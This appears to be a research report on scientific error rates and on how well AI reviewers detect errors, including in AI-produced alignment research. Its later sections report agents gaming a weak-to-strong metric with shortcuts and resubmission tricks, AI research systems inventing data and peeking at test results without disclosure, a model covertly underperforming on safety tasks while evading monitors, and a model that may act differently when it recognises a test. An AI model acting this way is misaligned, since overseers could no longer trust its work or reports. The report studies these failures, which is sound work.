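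Machine-learning papers show similar delays. The overstated dataset from 2018 and the invalid proof from 2020 were still in the published papers when Bianchi and colleagues checked them in 2025. Organised replication has also been slow. The psychology project reported its results 7 years after the original studies appeared, the cancer project took 9 to 11 years, and SCORE took 8 to 17. The economists were faster, taking 2 to 5 years.

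These intervals show how long an error can survive, not how long correction typically takes. They leave out mistakes that authors fix within weeks and those nobody has found yet. A failed replication also doesn't correct the original paper, which readers may keep citing.

AI could shorten the search for errors. Bianchi and colleagues' checker costs less than $0.50 per paper, and 157 of the 207 corrections it proposed for confirmed mistakes were right. Gehrunger recommends that mathematicians run their older papers through an AI check as well. But someone still has to confirm each mistake and publish a correction. Jané and Mvududu send every audit to the journal concerned and keep a public log of the correspondence until the journal decides what to do.

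### A range of base rates by field

The evidence measures several different things, so a single error rate for science would be misleading.

| Field | What researchers measured | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Social and behavioural science | Findings that did not replicate | 38–64% |
| Social and behavioural science | Results that others could not reproduce from the original data or its sources | 9–26% |
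| Cancer biology | Positive effects that did not replicate | 57–60% |
| Machine learning | Papers with a substantive mistake visible in the text | about 18–36% |
| Mathematics preprints | Papers with a counterexample to a central claim | 1–6% |

Replication rates are the best starting point for judging whether a typical finding in social science or cancer biology is true, and they suggest roughly even odds. However, the rate of failed replications overstates the share of papers with a major error that a reviewer could have caught. For social science, a more defensible estimate of that share is 10% to 25%, based on attempts to reproduce published results, though some of those attempts failed because files were missing.

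A reasonable range for the rate of major errors visible in the text of machine learning papers is 5% to 20%. The upper end is close to the 18% estimated from Bianchi and colleagues' results. The lower end allows for their broad definition of a substantive mistake, and is close to the rate of major errors Gehrunger found in the earlier mathematics papers.

All of these papers except the mathematics preprints had passed review. The error rate among submissions should be higher, but perhaps not by much. If reviewers reject 30% of flawed papers and 5% of sound ones, a 10% error rate after review implies a rate of about 13% before it.

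Bianchi and colleagues did not report results for alignment papers separately. Theoretical alignment work may have error rates closer to those in mathematics, while experimental work can go wrong in the same ways as other machine learning research. An alignment paper without mistakes can still report a result that would not replicate, for instance because its authors published only the most striking of several outcomes. The range for machine learning is a sensible starting point for major errors in alignment papers, but the share of unreliable findings could be as high as the roughly 50% seen in social science. Estimates of how many flawed alignment papers reviewers would accept should therefore cover base rates from 5% to 50%.

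## How many errors AI reviewers catch and how many they invent

An AI reviewer is a language model, or a system built on one, that reads a paper and reports its faults. In 2026 several teams tested AI reviewers by planting errors in papers, as medical journals had once done to test human reviewers. The strongest systems found 60% to 80% of the errors in most of these tests. One model found nearly all of the errors in the BMJ's test papers, where human reviewers had found about 30% of the major ones. The weakest systems found almost none, and even the strong ones reported some errors that did not exist.

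### The BMJ papers again

In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California released a preprint in which 15 language models reviewed the papers from the BMJ training trial. The models found between 53% and 99% of the errors and people found about 27%, according to a report in the Russian science magazine N + 1 (Gomenyuk, 2026, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna found 94% and 86%. Geekweek's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?* reports that Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, and 99% in newer papers.

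The BMJ manuscripts are more than 20 years old, and researchers have discussed their errors in print, so the answers might have been in the models' training data. Rust's team therefore added randomised trials from 2026 with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 did at least as well on these, so memorisation probably doesn't explain its score.

The 27% figure for human reviewers may include the five minor errors in each paper as well as the nine major ones, since reviewers in the original trial caught an average of 29% to 33% of the major errors. This hardly affects the comparison, because even the self-taught reviewers, on the third paper, averaged only 37% of the major errors, well below the 53% that the weakest model found.

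Two Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews, and the top-scoring reviewer, Opus 5.5, is also a Claude model. The graders used a fixed answer key and did not know which model had written each review, which leaves less room for favouritism than asking them which review is better. A lenient grader could still give credit for a vague complaint about randomisation. Such leniency is a reason to doubt the small gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but not the large gap between the models and people. If the graders had wrongly credited a third of Opus 5.5's catches, its detection rate would still be about 64%.

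Some of the gap probably comes from BMJ reviewers who stopped early, whereas a model usually lists every fault it finds. The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per review, compared with just under two hours for the BMJ's reviewers.

In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) agrees that AI is good at spotting errors but objects that this test has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences. A model trained on thousands of randomised trials can identify what each should contain. Gomenyuk compares the models to a spellchecker and notes that an error in an article doesn't always mean the study behind it was flawed.

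### Tests on other papers

Other researchers planted different errors in different fields, and no system came close to 99%. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The errors ranged from statistical mistakes to measures that did not capture what the authors said they captured. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, found 71 of them for about $0.30 per paper. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, found 30.

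Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, got almost the same top score with papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and machine learning. They used one language model to write the errors and another to check them. Their best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the errors. It reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions, equations and claims, so it can detect when a later passage conflicts with an earlier one. GPT-5.5 alone, given a single prompt, found 59.8%.

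Physicists and computer scientists built a test that also measures false alarms. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, and had 12 systems review both altered and unaltered copies of every paper. One system was their own, Skepthical, which looks up cited papers, runs code to check numbers and uses algebra software to check equations.

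Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, took 200 articles that had already passed review at 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each. The best of four current models found 60.5% of the flaws, the lowest top score of any test in this section, and the worst found 17%.

| Study | Papers | Planted errors | Detection rate, worst to best system |
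|---|---|---|---|
| Rust's team | BMJ test papers and 2026 trials | 14 types | 53–99% |
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | 100 | 30–71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 in eight fields | 4 types | 12–72% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics | 177 | 1–71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in machine learning | 180 | 2–81% |
| Hamroun | 200 in science and medicine | 1 per paper | 17–61% |

Only the study by Rust's team compares AI reviewers with a large group of people on the same errors. The other studies show how many errors AI reviewers miss, but not whether human reviewers would have caught more.

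### Why the results range so widely

AI reviewers find some kinds of error much more easily than others. The table shows the results for the two strongest systems in Zubeldia's test, Skepthical and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions.

| Type of error | Astrophysics: GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics: Skepthical | Machine learning: GPT-5.5 | Machine learning: Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong account of a cited paper | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
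| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| General, such as contradictions in the text | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |

AI reviewers scored high on numerical errors, while human readers found only about 5% of the discrepancies in Cole's study. The planted errors included swapped digits, percentages that added up to more than 100, and figures in the abstract that differed slightly from those in the body. An AI reviewer can compare every number in a paper with every other, which few people have the patience to do. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) also reports high detection of logical contradictions planted in conference papers.

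False descriptions of cited papers are harder to catch because the reviewer has to know or look up what those papers say. In astrophysics, Skepthical found far more of these errors than any other system because it has to retrieve the cited papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have retrieved them too but never did. Retrieval made little difference in machine learning, which Zubeldia and colleagues think is because the models already knew that field's literature well enough to recognise many of the false descriptions. A model may therefore do worse on a new or obscure topic than its scores on familiar ones suggest.

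The choice of model matters at least as much as the type of error. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked three leading models to write a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found 1–2% in both fields. This fits You and colleagues' warning against training AI to imitate human reviews, although the model's small size may also explain its poor score.

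Detailed instructions can double a system's score. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, Claude Code found 29% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions on what to check, the same model with the same tools found 61%. In machine learning, its score rose from 34% to 73%. It only read each paper and replied when given the short request, but with the detailed instructions it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check the papers' claims. Hamroun asked for peer-review reports rather than a search for errors, which may help explain the low scores on the journal articles.

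The studies also grade differently. Nguyen and colleagues counted an error as found only if a comment quoted roughly the right passage and a language model judged that it explained the right problem. Their best system found 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis and 83% of false claims, but only 47% of small changes to equations and numbers. Zubeldia's systems did much better on mathematics. Nguyen and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, and this may have lowered scores most on equations.

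Some of the planted errors may not have been errors. Nguyen and colleagues examined a sample of 40 by hand and judged 33 valid, two invalid and five ambiguous. A reviewer was right to ignore an invalid one, but the test counted this as a miss. The doubtful cases were mostly altered numbers and altered claims about evidence.

Researchers also choose how hard to make their tests. The models found nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so he replaced them with subtler ones. GPT-5.5 might find more than 71% of the errors in real psychology papers if most are simple, or fewer if the common ones are of the kinds that models miss. Errors written by a language model may also be ones that other language models tend to notice.

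A strong model with detailed instructions will probably find 60% to 80% of the errors that a careful reader could establish from the text. Litvak, Nguyen and Zubeldia tested models from the first half of 2026 and Rust's team tested later ones, so the newest models may do better. It is harder to predict how many flaws in a study's design a model will find. The best system found 85% of them in Nguyen's test, but the best model in Hamroun's found only 60.5% of a mixture of methodological and statistical flaws. None of these tests used a collection of safety papers. Zubeldia's machine-learning papers are probably the closest, but that test leaves out missing controls and inadequate experiments, which are common reasons to doubt a claim that a model is safe.

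### Errors that every system misses

Different AI reviewers find partly different errors, so combining them helps. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together found 91 of the 100 errors, and adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. In Nguyen's test, OpenAIReview found 83.3% of the errors when the researchers combined its results from six models, compared with 71.6% for the best single model. Running the same model three times on Litvak's papers found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems, not from repeated attempts.

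But their misses overlap much more than they would by chance. If the 11 systems in Litvak's results had missed errors independently, each at its own rate, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would be about 1 in 6,500 by the pooling formula. Together they would almost certainly have found all 100 errors, but they missed seven. By the same calculation, Nguyen's six models would together have found more than 99% of the errors. They missed 17%, although invalid test errors could account for some of that.

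Combining systems also produces many more comments to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper. All 11 systems together made 3,641, about seven times as many, and found 22 more errors. Many of those comments must be duplicates that software could merge, but somebody would still have to decide which of the rest were right. At five minutes per comment, checking GPT-5.5's comments on one paper would take more than four hours, about as long as a person typically spends on a first review.

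The seven errors that every AI system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statements about registering their plans in advance and reporting all their measures, experimental conditions and exclusions. Without those statements, readers can't tell whether the authors tried many analyses and reported only those that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask. Litvak doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so readers can't calculate a detection rate for them.

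*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) also found that language models could recognise when a trial report had covered an item well, but could not reliably detect omissions or flawed methods. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when they had both the original document and the shortened one, whereas an AI reviewer normally has only the shortened one.

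Human reviewers are also weak at noticing missing information, though people with a checklist did much better in Chauvin's study. The CONSORT result suggests that a checklist may not help AI as much, but the models tested are at least a year old. Until someone repeats the CONSORT study with newer models, it would be unwise to assume that an AI reviewer and a human reviewer will each notice missing information that the other overlooks.

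### False alarms

Unlike Litvak, Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms, which planted errors alone can't reveal. They collected the definite errors that each system reported in the unaltered papers and checked them with software and panels of language models.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of these reports were clearly false. Skepthical did especially well, with about three false reports out of 106 in astrophysics and four out of 99 in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions made nine false reports out of 69 in machine learning. Each field had 15 papers, so Skepthical wrongly faulted at most 20% of the papers in astrophysics and 27% in machine learning, and GPT-5.5 wrongly faulted at most 60% in machine learning. The true shares are lower if some papers received several false reports, and not every false report would have been serious enough to affect a decision.

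Mathematical complaints were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of those about astrophysics papers and 67% of those about machine-learning papers were false. Bianchi and colleagues' checker did much better on machine-learning papers, perhaps because a second model had already removed many of its false alarms. The grading may also explain part of the difference, because Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which of these complaints were false. That gives Skepthical an advantage over its competitors.

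Authors' reactions provide a different view. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online and collected votes on its comments over 13 weeks, during which it reviewed about 1,100 papers. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A language model sorted the disliked comments by the probable reason:

| Probable reason for the dislike | Comments |
|---|---|
| The comment was wrong | 109 |
| The comment was correct but the author dismissed it | 63 |
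| The point was trivial | 49 |
| The comment demanded unreasonable detail | 43 |
| The software had misread the file | 18 |
| Unclear | 1 |

By this count, about 16% of the comments that received a vote were wrong. But users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, and they may be more likely to vote when a comment annoys them. Authors may also dislike valid criticism of their own work, as the 63 dismissed comments suggest.

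Human reviewers make false claims too, perhaps more often. King and Worthington found that AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews in their comparison. But a less careful AI reviewer can invent things. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that models described figures they had not been given, missed errors and gave inflated scores.

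Even an AI reviewer that is usually right can raise a false alarm about most papers if it comments often enough. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 averaged 19 comments per conference paper in Nguyen's study. If each comment had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 62% of papers would receive at least one wrong comment.

### Harsh verdicts and changing scores

AI reviewers are less reliable when they have to judge a whole paper. Before planting any flaws, Hamroun had the four models review the 200 published articles. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of the 800 reviews, and the share ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another.

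Some of these verdicts may have been justified, since papers in leading journals do contain errors. But the most lenient model recommended major changes to 35 articles and the harshest to all 200, so they disagreed about 165, and at least one of them was wrong about each of those. A model that gives every paper the same verdict can't help an editor choose between papers. A harsh model can also miss serious flaws. It could reject an altered article for a minor fault and miss the planted one, and the authors might then fix the minor fault and resubmit with the planted flaw still in place.

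The number of comments an AI reviewer makes may be more informative than its verdict. Nguyen and colleagues paired strong conference papers with weak ones, using citations, awards and reviewers' scores as signs of quality. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. But the papers in each pair came from opposite ends of the quality range, as judged by human opinion, so the result is only weak evidence of how well AI reviewers can tell a sound paper from a similar one with a single fatal flaw.

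The same model can also give the same paper different scores on different runs. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of papers from the ICLR conference. GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent model, but it gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers. One different score is enough to exclude a paper from that figure, so individual runs differ less often than it may suggest. If every run had the same chance of departing from a paper's usual score, a chance of about 5.5% would produce this result. The changes probably affect some papers much more than others, particularly those on the border between two scores.

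Scores from different human reviewers vary more than this. Repeating an AI review can show whether its score is stable, but Litvak's repeated runs suggest that it is a poor way to find errors the model missed. Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that authors can also mislead AI reviewers with text aimed at them.

### Comparing whole reviews

King and Worthington base their claim that AI reviews are now better than human ones on a comparison of complete reviews. They used 124 draft papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment in detail on academics' papers before journal submission. Of 74 authors surveyed, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every paper twice, first with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, then with instructions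 written for an AI and access to web search, which it used about 12 times per review.

GPT-5.5, acting as judge, preferred Claude's reviews in 132 decided comparisons, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors who compared reviews without knowing who had written them chose Claude's in 26 of 30 cases, according to a Chinese news report, Xinzhiyuan's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026).

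Li doubts that either kind of judge could tell which review was better. AI models tend to think alike, so GPT-5.5 may have preferred Claude's reviews because it would have made the same points. King and Worthington anticipated part of this objection by using a judge from a different company, rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether style affected the result, and checking the reviews' claims against the papers. These precautions address a preference for AI prose, but two models could still overlook the same flaw. Li also objects that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a reviewer would. An editor who hasn't found a paper's fatal flaw won't know that a polished review has missed it. The researchers also planted no errors, so the comparison can't provide a detection rate.

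Authors know their papers better than editors do, but they also benefit from lenient reviews. The largest survey of authors comes from the AAAI-26 conference, where each paper's reviews included one by an AI. Li reports that authors preferred the AI reviews on more criteria than they preferred the human reviews. They said the AI's main faults were nitpicking, excessive length and weak judgement of the big picture. Li also cites a study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

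Comparisons of human and AI reviews at medical journals also disagree. King and Worthington cite one of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria. The results may depend on which models the researchers used and on whether the judges preferred thorough reviews or ones that made a few important points.

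People and AI reviewers seem to concentrate on different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared official human reviews of 70 conference papers with comments from three AI systems. On average, about 7 paragraphs in each paper drew comments from both people and AI, 9 from people only, and about 15 from AI only. People wrote 80% of the comments about a paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new, while the AI systems wrote about two thirds of the comments on experiments and mathematics. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*, Stanford researcher James Zou similarly says that AI is strongest at finding inconsistencies and technical problems that someone can check, and weaker at judging whether research is new or important.

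Li worries most about what will happen when AI reviews become part of the ordinary process, which none of the studies Li found had tested realistically. Journals usually require authors to answer every point in a review. Authors at AAAI-26 did not have to answer the AI reviews, so their approval of those reviews may not carry over to journals that require answers. Li has seen an AI raise more than 30 points about a single paper. Authors who must answer all of them may have less time for the one that matters, and an editor may find it harder to notice if that point goes unaddressed. Li would prefer journals to use AI to comment on human reviewers' drafts, and cites a study in which such feedback helped.

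## Whether errors in AI-produced research are harder to catch

Most of the detection rates so far come from papers that people wrote. Bowkis and colleagues expect lower rates for research by AI agents, because training will remove the errors people notice and because agents will make mistakes no reviewer thinks to look for. Some of the agents' arguments may be too hard for people to follow, and reviewers may have to hurry because there is so much to read. Reviewers have already approved at least one AI-written paper with serious faults. But the researchers who inspected it did not inspect comparable papers by people, so this case doesn't show that reviewers miss AI errors more often than human ones.

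### Training for approval

Developers train AI agents partly on human ratings of their work, which makes the agents more likely to produce work like the examples that were rated highly. An error that a rater notices lowers the rating, so the agent learns to avoid it, but training does nothing to discourage errors that nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the errors left after training will mostly be ones that reviewers tend to miss. Human researchers also learn which faults get a paper rejected, but the pressure on them is weaker.

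Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 60% of the obvious errors and 5% of the subtle ones, and each round of training removes the share of each kind that they catch.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Detection rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 20 | 51% | 59 |
| After three rounds | 6 | 17 | 20% | 19 |

The detection rate falls by more than half, but so does the number of errors that get through. On these assumptions the research has improved, but reviewers who used to find 61 errors and now find five may misjudge by how much and think that hardly any are left. The outcome is worse if training teaches the agent to disguise errors rather than avoid them. If half of the obvious errors that disappeared came back in a subtle form, reviewers would miss about 63, slightly more than before.

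AI systems produce convincing errors. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 five small unsolved problems from their own branch of mathematics, which they expected a strong student to solve within a day. GPT-5's proofs for three of them were nearly correct, and one refuted what they had expected to be true. Its proofs for the other two looked convincing at first, but a detailed examination revealed deep flaws.

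Something similar happened in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten research problems that a group of mathematicians posed to test AI. According to Scientific American, the models the group tried produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. OpenAI then published its own model's attempts. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says the company first thought its proof for the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis.

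In both cases, specialists found the flaws once they had checked the details. Current models are much better at mathematics than GPT-5 was. Neither case shows that training for approval made the errors convincing, because a model that has read thousands of correct proofs will write in their style even without that training. A better test would compare research by the same model before and after training for approval. No one has yet done this with whole papers, so this part of the argument is still a prediction, though a reasonable one.

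### Mistakes that people would not make

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called scheming_test.py. If the model being tested can see the file's name, it may behave well because the name reveals the test. The code may run correctly and the paper may report the results accurately, but the results don't show how the model behaves when it has no sign of being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer has little reason to look for the problem, and the paper might not mention the file.

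The same leak could happen less visibly. Language models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognise an AI-written test by its wording. Both examples are hypothetical, and both problems are easy to fix once someone has thought of them, unlike a false theory that every reviewer shares.

Invented references are a well-documented kind of AI error. Human authors often get details of a reference wrong, but they seldom cite a paper that doesn't exist. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched for such references in 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, they counted a reference as fabricated if its title was missing from four large databases, including Google Scholar. They found 4,046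 among 97.1 million references.

There were about four fabricated references per 10,000 biomedical papers throughout 2023. The rate began to climb in mid-2024 and reached 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. By then, one paper in 277 contained at least one fabricated reference. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reports that three people checked a sample of 500 entries without seeing the detection software's verdicts, and that 91% of the references the software had called fabricated were fabricated. A constant rate of false alarms could not produce a rise this large. Nobody measured how many fabricated references the software missed.

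A reviewer could have caught any of these by searching for the title. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that publishers had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the affected papers, none of them because of the references. The affected papers included 79 systematic reviews, which can influence medical guidelines.

However, these figures don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many fabricated references authors, reviewers and editors removed before publication. They may have removed many, since earlier studies that CIDRAP mentions estimated that 30% to 69% of the biomedical references language models generate are fabricated. A fabricated reference shows that the authors didn't check their text, but it may not affect the paper's conclusion.

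Papers written mainly by AI have the problem far more often. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe a conference that required an AI to be each paper's main author. Their software searched the web for every reference in the 253 complete submissions, and only 111 submissions (44%) had no problems. Some of the references it flagged may be real papers that the search missed. Nature reports that newer models still made things up in a second round of First Proof problems in 2026, even when instructed to check their references.

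There is therefore good evidence that AI makes at least one unfamiliar kind of mistake and that reviewers miss some of these mistakes. But software can easily find invented references. Cases like the test file are more worrying, and there are no comparable counts of them.

### AI-written papers and their reviewers

The most closely examined AI-written paper came from The AI Scientist, a system made by the Japanese company Sakana AI. It proposes ideas, writes and runs code, and drafts the paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which also appeared in *Nature*, describes how the researchers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones.

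Two of the papers did not meet the bar for acceptance. The third received scores of 6, 7 and 6. The researchers withdrew it, as they had planned from the start, but the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it otherwise. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. People also helped by choosing three of about 40 ideas that the system generated, running each several times, and submitting the best paper from each set.

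The successful paper tested whether an extra penalty during training would help a neural network combine familiar elements in new ways, and reported that it didn't. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) published two of the three reviews and their own assessment of the paper in *The AI Scientist-v2*. The reviewers wanted a clearer explanation of why the penalty should work, and tests on other networks and tasks. The researchers inspected the code and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%. A network can do well on examples it has already seen without having learned anything general, so the overlap could make the paper's results unreliable.

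The text also had errors. One caption misinterpreted a graph, and another graph contradicted the paper's claim about which network did better. Neither of the published reviews mentions these errors or the overlap. The paper also didn't make clear that the penalty applied to the network's input, and readers could easily assume it applied to the "hidden state". The reviewer who gave the paper its highest score, a 7, made this mistake when summarising it.

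However, reviewers of human work miss the same kinds of error. Cole's readers overlooked contradictions in a paper written by people, and a reviewer who reads only the text can't find overlapping data, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Nobody examined the code behind the workshop's 40 other papers, and some of those papers may have had similar faults. The reviewers and the researchers also agreed that only this paper was good enough for the workshop. *The AI Scientist* (2024) had warned that the system's first version might implement an idea incorrectly and that this "can be difficult to catch".

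Reviews at Agents4Science were also mixed. Three AI reviewers read every paper, a human expert read the 79 that scored highest, and the organisers accepted 48. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called one paper groundbreaking and "technically flawless", but the human expert suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the good results. Papers in which AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Reviewers seem to have noticed that these papers were weaker, but this doesn't show how many errors remain in the accepted papers.

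Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for faults that would not be visible in a finished paper. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, which no model could have seen in training, and gave it to two AI research systems, including the second version of The AI Scientist. Both systems sometimes made up their own data or used only part of the data provided, without saying so in the paper. Both also looked at results on the test data when choosing which experiments to report, which makes a method look better than it is. People do this too, but here it was built into how the systems work, so it could affect every paper they write.

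### Agents that optimise a safety measure

Alignment researchers have now watched agents do research in their own field. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is to find a training method that brings out as much of the stronger model's ability as possible. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

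PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak model's score, S is the strong model's score after learning from the weak model's labels, and C is the strong model's score after learning from correct labels. If W is 60%, C is 80% and S is 65%, the PGR is 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 on the task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000.

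The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. On coding questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some found the correct answer by changing a single answer, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. The team did detect and disqualify these entries, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

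Some of the shortcuts would have passed a standard check. Researchers often test a method on a different kind of data to see whether it worked only because of a quirk in the original set. On the mathematics and coding tasks, some shortcuts also worked on the new data. Someone had to look at how the method worked to see that it wasn't using the weak model's labels.

The researchers could understand the leading legitimate methods when they inspected them. Most were simple, though the researchers would not have thought of a few of them. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and checking the methods took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's claim that judging research is easier than producing it, although Leike co-wrote the paper.

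The high score of 0.97 was still a poor guide to how useful the methods would be elsewhere. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and the second-best made coding results worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers found these limits by running the methods on new problems, and a reviewer who saw only the original score would probably have expected better results.

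Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, answer part of Bowkis and colleagues' argument. Their agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Fixed tests measured whether each method worked, so a merely persuasive argument could not raise its score. For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The team monitored the agents and excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

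People chose the tests in both studies. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start designing the measures too, and a flaw in a measure would affect all the later research that relied on it. Fixed tests also can't show what good results on today's models imply about a more capable model.

### Hard arguments and hurried readers

Research could eventually depend on concepts that people don't have. A reviewer might then be able to check individual steps but not tell whether the whole argument makes sense. Anthropic calls this possibility "alien science". There is little sign of it so far in alignment research, since Wen's team could follow what its agents had done.

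An argument can also be difficult because it is long. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that in the second First Proof round, one AI solved a problem with a strategy that the problem's authors had considered but found too tedious. People may also find such a proof too tedious to check carefully. However, the claim that reviewers will be unable to follow alignment research is still a prediction about future systems.

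The evidence is clearer that AI can produce research faster than people can check it. GPT-5 took less than three minutes to write the first of its proofs for Feldman and Karbasi. Checking took so much longer that they limited their study to five problems and one model. Chen and colleagues say that their agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them. They put the cost at about $4 an hour per agent, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

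If the amount of research grows and the number of reviewers doesn't, each paper gets less time or some papers get no review. Bowkis and colleagues expect hurried reviewers to miss more. The experienced readers in Cole's study who took their time did better than average, though their experience may explain part of that. The growth in volume is well documented, but the size of its effect on error detection is not, because none of the trials with AI-written papers varied how long reviewers had. Bowkis and colleagues also worry that work by copies of one model will share errors, which matters most when someone combines many papers into an overall safety assessment.

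### Easy errors, better models and fuller records

Many current AI errors are fairly easy to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues concede. At Agents4Science, all three AI reviewers noticed that one paper's abstract did not match its contents. The paper was also inconsistent about which gene best predicted patients' outcomes. Such errors are unlikely to mislead a careful reader for long.

Newer models also show less visible misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test using difficult or impossible tasks, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it had permission to work on in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. However, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. The fall in visible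 misbehaviour is good news, but it would also happen if training removed only the faults that people notice.

The strongest reply to the claim that errors in AI-produced research are harder to catch is that this research can come with a complete record of how it was done. Human researchers usually publish what worked and leave out what they tried first. An agent's logs can include every command, failed experiment and discarded result. A reviewer with those logs could see that an agent had tried 20 prompts and reported one, which would be almost impossible to tell from the paper alone.

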